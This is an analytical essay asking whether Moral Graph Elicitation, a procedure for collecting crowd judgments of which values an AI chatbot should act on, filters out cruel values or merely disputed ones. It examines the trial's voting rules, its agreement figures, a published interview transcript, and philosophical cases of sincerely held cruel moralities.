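# Whether crowd judgments of which values are wiser filter out cruel values

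## What would it mean for a crowd to filter out cruel values?

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a procedure for finding out which values a large group of people would want an AI chatbot to act on. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a difficult situation, and the participants then judge which of two values is wiser there. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the procedure and a trial with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They hope that developers will one day train the language models behind chatbots on the result. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid for the first run, under the name Democratic Fine-Tuning.

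The designers report that Republicans and Democrats came to agree about which values are wiser, even on abortion. That is good news for anyone worried about political deadlock, but it is much less clear whether the process filters out cruel values. People might agree because they recognise a cruel value when they see it next to a better one. They might also agree because contentious values dropped out and only pleasant ones remained, in which case a cruel value that nobody disputes would remain too.

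### One pass through the procedure

One question in the trial came from an imaginary parent whose 10-year-old son "refuses to do his homework" and spends all his time at his computer. The parent wants to know how to make him behave properly. Participants who chose this question had to say what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

Suppose a participant replies that the boy needs discipline. The interviewer, GPT-4 with a set of instructions, asks what she pays attention to when she makes such choices herself. If she offers only a rule, it asks what good the rule is meant to protect. If she gets stuck, it asks for a story from her own life or about someone she admires. It then uses her answers to write a values card, a short statement of one value with a list of what a person who holds it looks out for. She can edit the card until it suits her. One card from the trial, "Inspiring Discipline",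 lists examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards their passions.

GPT-4 then compares the two cards in a given context, here "when motivation is an issue". It identifies what both values were really about (in this case, achievement and personal growth), what the holder of the discipline card had missed, and how the entries on that card would change. It uses this to write a transition story, a first-person account of someone who moves from one value to the other. The narrator of this one used to force himself through routines and ended up exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, he read about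 it for hours without having to force himself, and concluded that curiosity gets a person further. Each participant reads three such stories and judges whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

If enough participants agree, the pair gets an edge, an arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" that holds only for that context. Klingefjord and colleagues require a simple majority. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial by their organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes a stricter rule. The designers discard an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers scatter widely over the options. This report lists four options, the extra one being that the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns. A vote of sixty to forty would pass the majority rule and probably fail the stricter one.

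The cards and the arrows between them make up the moral graph. The designers find the winning values with PageRank, a method from web search. A value ranks higher when arrows point to it, and higher still when those arrows come from values that many other arrows point to. Some pairs of values have no arrow between them. For instance, participants did not rank "Igniting Curiosity" against fostering a healthy family environment, because a person who moves from one to the other has started to care about something else without learning anything about what she cared about before.

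### What counts as a value, and as wiser

The designers use "value" in a narrow sense. They start from attentional policies, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. A woman choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, and may also look for somewhere that allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy matters to her beyond the choice of restaurant. Klingefjord and colleagues call such a criterion a constitutive attentional policy, because the person regards attending to it as part of living well. They define a value as "a set of constitutive attentional policies" that people often use together "in a shared choice context".

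By definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, "once they learn to choose by" A, "they no longer need to choose by" B. This may be because A "clarified what was really important about" B or "balanced it adequately with other important values".

Most of this comes from two philosophers. Charles Taylor describes people as using their values as a language for evaluating their options, so that one looks noble and another mundane. The designers take from him the restriction to criteria that are more than instrumental, and the idea of an epistemic gain, which is a move from one value to another that repairs an error or an omission in the old one. Such a gain needs only a comparison between where a person was and where she is now, not a final principle such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. The idea of balancing values comes from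 Ruth Chang, who describes how a "more comprehensive value" shows how two others fit together, for example when honesty should come before tact.

Because the definition is local in this way, people can use it without sharing a moral theory, but it also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a father shouts at his children and believes that he is after respect. He discovers that a week of cold silence gets him more respect than shouting did, so he stops shouting. In his view, the new value clarified what was important in the old one, which he no longer needs. The definition gives no grounds for telling him he is wrong. Other participants might still reject his value when they read the story, so whether the crowd filters out cruelty depends on why they answer as they do. The designers admit that their stories cannot guarantee that participants use "wiser" in the intended sense, and claim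 only that the stories make it more likely.

### What counts as cruel

Judith Shklar, a political theorist who made cruelty central to her work, defines it in *Putting Cruelty First* (1982) as the "wilful inflicting of physical pain on a weaker being" to cause anguish and fear. A wider definition of hers, quoted in The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, also includes emotional pain and allows the stronger party to act "to achieve some end, tangible or intangible". In both definitions the victim is the weaker party. The weakness can be personal, as with a child and a parent, or institutions can keep it in place. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, calls the institutional case public cruelty.

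The two definitions differ importantly in the purpose they require. Under the narrow one, the suffering is the aim, as when a boy trips a smaller boy in the school corridor every morning because he likes to see him cry. Under the wide one, it can be a means that the stronger party accepts, as when a father mocks his son's marks in front of the whole family to get him to do his homework, but would be happy to get the same result without the tears. People who are cruel in this second way usually plead necessity. Shklar says this of public atrocities, and reports that Montaigne and Montesquieu, the two French writers she follows, thought much of what princes called necessity was only wilfulness.

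Neither definition quite covers cruelty through indifference, since both require a deliberate act. A care home manager might cut the second night nurse to save money and never ask who will now lie in wet sheets until morning. She intends no suffering, but the residents suffer anyway, and it would be odd to call a crowd good at filtering out cruelty if it let this through. Such cases also belong because people who do cruel things on purpose often fail to see them as cruel. Shklar's examples include Uzbek, the harem owner in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, who believes that the women he torments all love him, and the Spanish conquerors who found it easier to deny that the people they were killing were human.

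Here, a cruel value is one that directs or excuses inflicting serious suffering or humiliation on others, whether or not its holder sees it as cruel. The designers use "value" more narrowly. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, they don't count things like "white supremacy" as values, and they expect the interview to find something more relatable underneath.

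A values card lists what its holder attends to, so it would reveal some kinds of cruelty more readily than others. If the corridor bully were honest, his card would show his cruelty. The father's card probably would not, because he uses mockery as a means to an end, and the designers want merely instrumental criteria kept off the card. His card would list only the achievement he wants for his son. Even the discipline card's entry about strategies for instilling discipline could mean a timetable or a belt. The manager's cruelty consists in what she fails to attend to, which a card does not list. If this is right, participants are best placed to catch cruelty like the bully's, which hardly anyone defends.

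### Two filters and four cases

A moral filter is a procedure that lowers a value's standing because the value is cruel, even when most participants hold it. A consensus filter removes values because participants disagree about them, whatever their moral merit. In this section, a value is popular if most participants on every side hold it before voting starts, and unpopular if only a minority holds it and the rest dispute it. The examples in the table come from an imaginary town where most parents think that public shaming is good for a lazy child.

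| Value | Example | Moral filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and humane | Listen to a frightened child before giving advice | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Popular and cruel | Shame a lazy child in public | Lowers it | Keeps it |
| Unpopular and humane | Never discipline a child through shame or fear | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Unpopular and cruel | Enjoy a weaker child's tears | Lowers it | Removes it |

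If parents in a town vote against taking pleasure in bullying and for listening to frightened children, the result doesn't show whether the vote filters out cruel values or just unpopular ones, because either filter would produce it. The two filters give different results only when a cruel value is popular or a humane one is unpopular, so only those cases can test which filter is at work.

Montaigne was a magistrate at Bordeaux in the sixteenth century, when, as Shklar recounts, torture had spread throughout the official world, in both church and state. He insisted that any punishment beyond plain killing was cruel, though the church authorities explicitly objected. If someone had asked his fellow magistrates which view was wiser, a filter based on their consensus would most likely have kept the view that accepted torture and discarded his.

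MGE falls partly on each side of this. Its designers reject plain vote-counting, which in their view selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". A value that few people hold can win under MGE if many people judge it wiser after reading it, and the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped before the trial that minority values would often rise this way. Its example is a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose card other people recognise as better than what they would have done themselves. But the rule for recording an edge depends only on agreement. When participants split over a comparison, the designers leave it out. Both cards stay in the graph, but a value rises only through the edges pointing to it, so a humane value whose superiority people keep disputing stays low. If MGE filters out cruelty, then, it does so through the participants' own judgments, because the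 counting does not distinguish cruel values from humane ones.

A crowd may also filter out cruelty only where most of its members already reject it, a possibility that falls between the two filters. Suppose people choose between a cruel value and a humane one, and vote exactly as they felt beforehand. If nine in ten already find the cruel value repugnant, the arrow points to the humane one. If five in ten do, there is no arrow. If only one in ten does, the arrow points to the cruel value, and the graph records it as the wiser. Even if the nine in ten rejected the value because it is cruel, the filter works only where people who reject it are the majority. In a trial whose participants already reject the cruelties in question, this crowd would produce the same results as one with a true moral filter. This kind of crowd should probably be the default assumption, since it requires only that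 people vote as they already think.

Evidence that the crowd does more than repeat its prior opinions would have to come from people who change sides. If four in ten parents in the imaginary town reject public shaming before the vote, and eight in ten judge the humane value wiser after reading a story about it, then prior opinion does not explain the result. The story might, though, because GPT-4 wrote it to make the change from shaming to the humane value look like a gain. A different comparison could show whether cruelty as such counts against a value. Suppose two approaches to homework have a dozen supporters each, and one is to teach everything in Latin while the other is to teach with a cane. A filter based only on consensus would treat them alike, but people who respond to cruelty should rank the cane lower.

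## What did the moral-graph experiment find about agreement across party lines?

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One was the question from the parent whose son won't do his homework. Another came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what to do. The third was "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?", about the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in 2021. Half the participants finished within about 15 minutes.

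Many people described the same value in different words, so the designers had a language model merge two cards if following either one would mean paying attention to exactly the same things. When they checked with participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

The Meaning Alignment Institute gives other examples of agreement besides the preference for curiosity over discipline. On abortion, participants thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also thought ChatGPT should help people find mentors or explore their options rather than give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought it was better still to help people think critically about those viewpoints.

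All of this agreement is about how to advise someone, and nobody had to change their mind about abortion to reach it. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning*, Joe Edelman, one of the designers, explains that part of what lies behind the slogan "My Body, My Choice" is the value of letting people wrestle with their own decisions, which turns out not to divide the parties. The host, Spencer Greenberg, replies that this removes the conclusion, and Edelman agrees. Removing it is sensible for a chatbot that serves both parties, but a Republican and a Democrat can agree that the girl should think hard about her decision and still disagree completely about what she may do.

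### A Republican, a Democrat and a third value

To check for agreement across party lines, the designers searched their data for cases where a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and both judged a third value, C, wiser than the one they had voted for. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports "many instances" of this but gives no number. It published the query and the data with its report, so others could work out how common these cases are.

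Without that count, the result shows only that such cases exist. Suppose ten Republicans chose "Inspiring Discipline" and ten Democrats chose a card about a healthy family environment. If three people on each side judge "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than their own card, nine of the 100 possible Republican-Democrat pairs fit the pattern, even though seven in ten on each side did not agree. Also, neither person in a pair has to compare "Igniting Curiosity" with the other's card. The Republican only has to judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and might still think the Democrat's card is wiser than both or is worthless.

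Both people judged another value wiser than the one they had voted for. Such judgments would count against the suspicion that a crowd just repeats its prior opinions, but we would need to know how many people in each party made them.

The edges give better evidence because of the rules for keeping them. The first report described a stricter rule than a simple majority, and Edelman gave rough thresholds for it in the interview. The designers dropped an edge if even 10% of voters thought it pointed the other way, or if about a third gave no clear answer or thought the two values were unrelated. If 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats vote on an edge, it can survive only if at most nine of them oppose it. Even if all nine are Republicans, that is only 18% of the Republicans, so an edge that divided the parties could not survive.

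In practice, far fewer people voted on each edge. Each participant read three stories, so there were at most 1,500 votes across 100 edges, an average of 15 per edge. With 15 voters, an edge passes if one person opposes it but fails if two do. If a fifth of Americans disagreed with an edge, a random sample of 15 would include at most one of them about one time in six. Luck could therefore explain why a few edges passed, but not why almost all the edges that the designers considered did. If they applied these thresholds throughout, outright opposition must have been rare among the people who voted.

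But Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant the three stories closest in theme to his or her own value, so the people who voted on an edge were not a random sample of the 500. Someone whose card was about faith would mostly have read stories about faith. The voters on an edge may therefore include few people from one of the parties, and the thresholds apply to all voters together, not to each party separately. With 12 Democrats and three Republicans, for instance, an edge would survive even if one of the Republicans opposed it.

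If people who wrote about discipline agree that curiosity is wiser, their verdict is more impressive than the same verdict from people who never cared for discipline. But this selection might also send a card that recommends harsh treatment mainly to voters who wrote something similar, and they may be the least likely to object.

Some evidence also suggests that the cards were too general to provoke much disagreement. In a separate step, participants were shown a mixture of cards and chose those that would be wise to apply to their question. They chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time, and cards written for one of the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. That may well be true, but if a card written about the Capitol riot suits a question about abortion equally well, perhaps hardly anyone would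 object to it anywhere. The result is hard to interpret because the designers had selected these cards for their closeness to the participant's own value, which could have made cards from all three questions look equally suitable.

### Which disagreements disappear

The table shows how five imaginary votes would turn out, with 100 people voting on whether the second of two values is wiser than the first. The stricter rule uses Edelman's rough thresholds.

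| Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated or unsure | Simple majority | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 3 | Edge | Edge |
| 70 | 9 | 21 | Edge | Edge |
| 55 | 5 | 40 | Edge | No edge |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Edge | No edge |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | No edge | No edge |

Under the stricter rule, any finished graph will show broad agreement, because the designers remove the edges that lack it. If they ran the procedure on a country close to civil war, they would get a smaller graph, but the remaining edges would still have few opponents. We therefore can't judge how much people agree from the finished graph alone, and have to look at the edges the designers discarded.

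The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two of the 71 potential edges with enough votes because people disagreed about which value was wiser. In a later paper, Klingefjord and colleagues say they leave out conflicts about 4% of the time. It is unclear how these figures fit together, since the paper has 100 edges and the earlier report started from only 71. The paper's looser majority rule may explain some of the difference.

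Most of the selection happened before anyone voted on an edge. A graph of 85 values has 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 edges can join fewer than 3% of them. Most of the other pairs probably have no interesting relation, so the low share isn't a failure in itself. But GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare by looking for values where one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. Pairs that people would have disagreed about strongly may never have been turned into stories for them to vote on.

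A moral graph shows disagreement only as a missing edge, although the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* describes it as capturing a community's values "including disagreements and trade offs". An edge is also missing when people think two values are unrelated, or when too few people voted. A missing edge between a harsh value and a gentle one in the finished graph therefore doesn't show whether participants disagreed about them or never saw them together.

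The designers handle cycles similarly. In a cycle, people judge value A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that cycles would show when groups were voting for their own interests, with one group's answers pointing one way and the other group's pointing back. It suggested removing the edges and votes involved and leaving such disputes to some other mechanism. In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and ignored its edges.

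The paper takes the lack of other cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent, but this is weak evidence. Connecting 85 values takes at least 84 edges, so a graph with 100 edges has few closed loops. A triangle whose arrows point at random forms a cycle only one time in four, and longer loops do so less often. Even random voting would probably have produced only a few small cycles.

### The 97% and the 89%

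When Greenberg asked about levels of agreement, Edelman said that the designers had to throw out something like 3% of the edges. "So 97% agreement (something) among Republicans-Democrats in America", he told Clearer Thinking. This is almost certainly the ratio from the first report, since 69 of 71 edges is 97.2%. (He also counts edges with too few votes among the 3%, which the first report had already excluded from the 71, but he was speaking from memory and giving round numbers.)

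The 97% figure is a percentage of edges, not of people. In the second row of the table, 70 of 100 people think the second value wiser, and the edge survives. If every vote had split that way, the designers could have reported 100% agreement by the same method, even though three in ten people did not agree. The actual votes may have been much closer to unanimous. The paper also reports that 97% of participants finished their interview with a values card, but that doesn't measure agreement either.

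A more useful figure would be the share of Republicans, and separately of Democrats, who voted for each edge. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which summarises the work of ten teams including the designers of MGE, describes another project that reported something like this. The Collective Dialogues team worked with American participants to draw up guidelines for AI assistants on divisive subjects such as vaccine information. Every guideline had the support of over 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans. Though lower than 97%, this figure is much better evidence of agreement across party lines because it counts people, and does so within each party.

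How much people agree also depends heavily on what they are asked. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports a study in which Americans rated how immoral various scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 5. A substantial share of them routinely gave opposite extremes, and for many scenarios the answers were spread almost as widely as random ones. Those participants judged acts, whereas participants in MGE compare two cards that are usually both appealing, after reading a story that presents the move from one to the other as progress. Both results can therefore be true of the same population. But disagreement about acts can't be dismissed as merely political, because cruel values lead to acts.

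The 89% is more confusing, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in different ways. In the main text, they showed each participant his or her own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said that it had. In an appendix, they write that they asked people with a "less wise value" whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. The appendix refers back to the main text for this result, so it is probably the same figure. (A further 89.1% in the abstract is the share who felt that the process represented them well.)

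A mother who wrote the discipline card and now sees "Igniting Curiosity" above it might call this fair because she has come to think that curiosity is wiser. She might also call it fair because most people voted that way and she accepts the result, as she might accept an election her candidate lost. If 89% of people with losing values endorsed the winner, that would be the best evidence in the trial that participants changed their minds, but if they only thought the placement fair, the figure shows that they trusted the procedure. The main text is probably more reliable, since it describes what participants saw and were asked.

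Even on the stronger reading, some participants may have gone along with the group, because they gave this answer about a value that others had already voted wiser than theirs. The evidence would be more convincing if people had compared the two cards both before and after reading the story, without knowing how anyone else had voted.

### Satisfaction compared with pol.is

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two studies on pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software looks for statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. Each study had 300 participants, again representative of the US. One repeated an earlier study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It asked people to help pick rules for an AI chatbot, starting with 25 comments from the original study. The other asked the abortion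 question from the MGE trial, starting with the first 25 answers that participants had typed to the interviewer in that trial.

Afterwards, the designers asked people in all three groups to rate their experience from 1 to 5, and counted 4 or above as agreement. The questions included whether their contributions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process. MGE scored higher on every question the designers considered relevant. In the MGE group, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute had earlier summarised the second result as respect for people "across the political divide", though by its own description the question was about other participants in general.

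The cause of the difference is unclear. People in the MGE trial had a private conversation with an attentive chatbot, which turned their answer into a well-written card. On pol.is, people read short comments from strangers, and in the abortion study the opening comments were answers the interviewer had not yet reworked. People might have been happier with pol.is if someone had polished those comments first. If so, the interview and the writing would explain the difference, rather than the judgments of which value is wiser.

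More importantly, none of these questions measured whether the winning values were good. In the imaginary town where most parents favour shaming lazy children in public, parents might feel that MGE represented them well, trust the result, and leave with more respect for each other, even if public shaming was among the winning values. High satisfaction could therefore occur with either kind of filter or with none.

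The Meaning Alignment Institute warns that participants' satisfaction is likely to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike, since its participants had never used a model trained on one. OpenAI adds that some of its grant teams found people recruited online to be unusually optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. This optimism might have raised the scores for both MGE and pol.is, but it wouldn't explain why MGE did better, because both used equivalent samples.

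### What the trial did not test

The designers did not deliberately enter a cruel value to see what would happen to it. In the examples they report, the losing values included following one's intuition, giving people a list of viewpoints and disciplining a child. People can reasonably prefer other values to these, but none is cruel as it stands, so the examples can't show which filter is operating.

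The homework question came closest. Edelman recalls in the interview that many participants began with values about rewarding good behaviour or setting strong routines. They then saw a value about understanding the child's concerns first, and participants very broadly agreed that it was better, even those who had begun with a stricter approach. This is probably the most encouraging result for the hope that MGE filters out cruelty, because people moved from a firmer way of treating a child to a gentler one. But rewards and routines are ordinary parenting. We don't know whether someone who believed in beating or humiliating the child would also have changed their mind, or whether a group would have if most of its members believed in it.

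A direct test for a moral filter would not be difficult. The designers could run the trial with parents who mostly approve of shaming and add two equally popular cards, one that is harmless and one that recommends shaming the boy in front of his family but is written as warmly as the others. If only the shaming card lost support, that would be evidence of a moral filter.

All the participants were American, which Klingefjord and colleagues attribute to cost. They say it is not yet known how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each person also took part only once. Many of the teams with OpenAI grants found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so it would be useful to know whether the same people would draw the same edges a month later.

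After the first run, the designers wanted to build a graph from 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world. They estimated that recruiting people and running the models would cost $50,000. In the 2024 paper, they wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord sought funding to train an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it, with a dataset and an academic paper to follow within four to six months. The project page now marks the grant as complete, but the final report there gives no results. According to the report, the money came from other sources, and readers are referred to the institute's newsletter.

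The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "Large-scale synthetic moral graph", which may be the same project, as funded and in progress. "Synthetic" suggests that a language model would generate the data, as in Klingefjord's proposal. Such a graph could be useful for training, but it would not show whether another crowd of people would agree. By June 2025, the institute was writing about a different subject, how to organise markets after very capable AI arrives. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the trial, no larger graph built from human votes, and no published evaluation of a model trained on one.

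## Are cruel values removed before anyone votes?

A few of the 500 Americans probably arrived with a cruel value, yet none of the cards that the designers describe is cruel. The designers' account suggests that cruel values would rarely reach the voters, although some may have reached them and lost.

The Meaning Alignment Institute does not count things like "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as values. Before the trial, it wrote that its techniques "get under" them. The interviewer looks for an underlying motive, such as "protecting my community" or "taking agency over my situation", that the person can agree is what they really cared about.

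Klingefjord and colleagues don't count ideological slogans as values. They call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, so both "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is Murder" qualify. They think many conflicts between values are illusory because one side is really a slogan, and they give this as the main reason they got a coherent graph on a subject like abortion. If they are right, much of the agreement across party lines came from the interviews, before anyone had judged one value wiser than another.

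A motive can be sincere and relatable and still leave out what its holder wants to do to other people. There is still a good case for looking for the motives behind slogans because, as the designers point out, people can adopt an ideology through peer pressure or because they enjoy sharing a cause. A man who thinks all companies should be run without bosses might care about listening to people with no power, or just about efficiency, and a chatbot would learn more from knowing which.

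### Four places where a value can change

Suppose the father who mocks his son's marks in front of the family takes part in the trial. He picks the homework question and types that the boy should be embarrassed in front of his relatives until he does some work.

The interviewer asks what good this is meant to achieve, and he answers sincerely that he wants his son to make something of his life. The interviewer has no particular reason to ask about the relatives again. The embarrassment is only a means to what he wants for his son, so it is left out.

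Given a separate prompt, GPT-4 then turns what remains into a card, choosing its title and wording. The institute says this wording makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. The father's card might be called "Nurturing Ambition", and someone who would have been appalled by the mockery will find nothing on it to object to.

Before showing the father his card, the software looks for similar existing cards. It compares the lists of what to attend to, ignoring the titles, and uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the father sees that card instead and says how well it represents him. One condition for a match is that the people behind the two cards would regard any difference between their lists as an oversight. Suppose his list still included "moments when he feels the family's disappointment". GPT-4 would have to predict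 whether he would call that line a mistake or insist on it. If it wrongly treated the line as a mistake and matched the cards, the line would disappear unless he noticed and complained.

Finally, GPT-4 has to find another card to compare with the bully's. It might easily find something that ambition and curiosity have in common. But if the bully's card somehow still described pleasure in a smaller boy's tears, there might be no other card to pair it with. It would then stay in the graph without arrows, and the crowd would have neither endorsed nor rejected it.

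If the voters preferred "Igniting Curiosity" to the father's card, that would be a reasonable choice, but nobody would have judged the mockery.

### An interview about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview, with a Christian woman who was answering the question from the girl considering an abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The designers had a language model score people's first answers for ideology, and it rated hers the most ideological of any answer to this question.

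The interviewer summed up her view as a belief that life is sacred and that people should follow religious teachings, and asked about a decision of her own. She cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. Looking back, she thought about how others would feel, how scared she had been, and how little she had considered the outcome. The interviewer asked whether thinking about these things helped her find the right path, and she said it did if she remembered to look to the Bible. When the interviewer then asked whether the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, she agreed.

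GPT-4 wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing (she had never used either word), actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. It doesn't mention the baby, pain, killing, or her remark about how others would feel.

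She approved of the card, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She refused again. The interviewer then asked whether the card was right for her own interactions with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value.

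Its reassurance is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the trial. The opening message had asked her how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the designers were building one graph for everybody. She stated her condition three times, but the card never included it. A model that followed her card would help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which she had said she could not support.

The process removed the demand to help only Christians from her card, which many people will welcome, but it also removed what she saw as an objection to cruelty, since she believed that a helpless child would suffer and die. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the card as a substantial reduction in ideology. They add that the winning value in this part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", reduces it further by directing ChatGPT to the user's own relationship with her faith and to her conscience.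 Their description of that value doesn't address whether anyone else gets hurt.

The definition of ideology makes this likely to happen elsewhere, because it doesn't distinguish defending a cruel arrangement from attacking it. "Slavery is theft" favours one social order over another just as much as "white supremacy" does. The prompt that scored people's first answers also treats "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology, and most protests against cruelty include such judgments. The designers used these scores only for analysis, not to remove anyone's answer. If the interviewer spoke to an abolitionist, it might produce a card about helping people live by their own choices, which is a good value, but one a slaveholder thinking only of himself could also endorse.

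The Meaning Alignment Institute had a similar worry, which it called "Leading the Witness". The chatbot might give people cards that don't represent their true position, or even plant false values that serve whoever runs the system. The survey after the trial is somewhat reassuring. People generally agreed that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and those whose first answers were more ideological were no less likely to agree. But the woman in the transcript might well have agreed too, because following her religion does matter to her, and the survey had no question about whether a card had left out something important.

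One transcript can't show how common this is, especially one that began with such an extreme answer. The designers say each winning value can be traced back to what individual participants wrote, so someone with access to the interviews could count how many people named a group they wanted to exclude, harm or protect, and how many of the resulting cards still mention that group.

### Can a cruel value count as a value?

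We can't conclude from a graph without cruel values that the participants rejected them. If bad values are not values by definition, no cruel value can appear in the graph, whatever the crowd thinks of it. If cruel values can count as values, some of them should get through the interviews, and we would have to see how the crowd responds to them, which the trial didn't test.

The designers could reply that they have discovered that anyone who looks hard enough beneath a bad value will find a good one. Their interviewer is poorly suited to test this claim, because it is instructed to keep asking questions until it can write a card, and it wrote one for almost everyone. To test the claim, it would need to be able to report that it had found only more contempt beneath someone's contempt.

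Taken literally, the definition of a value doesn't exclude cruelty, because a person only has to believe that something is part of living well. The designers add that a value connects a choice to something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", but this doesn't exclude cruelty either, since people have honoured terrible things.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to his senior officers in Posen, in occupied Poland, on 4 October 1943. The audience included around 50 senior SS figures, according to the history page *Himmler's Posen speech*. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses the speech to argue that a person can sincerely hold a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Himmler told the officers that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand. He said that to have endured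 this and remained "decent fellows" was a page of glory. Bennett believes that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but thought it his duty to act against it, and that doing so gave him nausea and stomach convulsions.

If GPT-4 wrote a card from this speech, it might list steadiness when a duty is hard to bear, decency under strain, and loyalty to comrades. Himmler presented these as admirable in themselves, so they seem to meet the definition. The card would not mention the murdered people, because he described killing them as a burden to be borne for a higher purpose, and the designers leave out whatever is merely instrumental. In another passage, included in The History Place's *Audio Excerpts from the speech given by Heinrich Himmler*, he requires SS men to be honest, decent, loyal and friendly to people of their own blood "and to no one else". Without those last five words, this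 would sound like an admirable value, similar to "protecting my community". The abortion interview, though about a far milder matter, shows how easily a card can omit such a restriction.

Bennett also discusses the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, whose morality he considers worse than Himmler's. Edwards wrote that the saints in heaven will see the torments of the damned and rejoice, partly because the sight will make them feel their own happiness more strongly. For these saints, attending to other people's suffering is part of the best possible life. If someone who held this view described it honestly, the suffering would belong on the card, where voters could see it and object.

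So the steps before the vote would probably let through some cruelty that people enjoy, but remove cruelty that they think is necessary. The second kind is probably much more common and a harder test for the voters.

Philosophers disagree about whether devotion to a cruel cause can make a life meaningful. John Kekes thinks it can, and gives dedicated Nazi and Communist mass murderers as examples. Landau (2011) quotes and criticises Kekes in *Immorality and the Meaning of Life*, and illustrates his view with Frank, a drunkard who joins the SS and gains a purpose, a sense of his own worth, and a connection to something greater than himself. Landau denies that Frank's life has become meaningful, because he thinks a meaningful life must have enough worth overall and Frank's crimes put his life far below that threshold. Frank may believe otherwise, but people can be wrong about this, just as they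 can be wrong about how well they play the violin.

The designers' definition would admit what Frank cherishes, but they could exclude it by adopting something like Landau's threshold. They might cite Charles Taylor in support, since much of their theory comes from him and Landau draws on him to claim that believing a life is meaningful doesn't make it so. Otherwise, a man's life could be meaningful because he thought it mattered that he had exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. But then GPT-4, or whoever writes its instructions, would have to decide which of a participant's convictions are worthy enough to show to the others. This would be a moral filter, and possibly a very good one, but it wouldn't depend on the crowd's judgment.

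More hopefully, a good interview might change the person as well as the card. The title of Bennett's paper refers to Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck's conscience tells him to turn Jim in, because all the principles he has learned favour Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off to do it, but when Jim calls him his only friend, Huck feels sick and can't go through with it, which he puts down to weakness.

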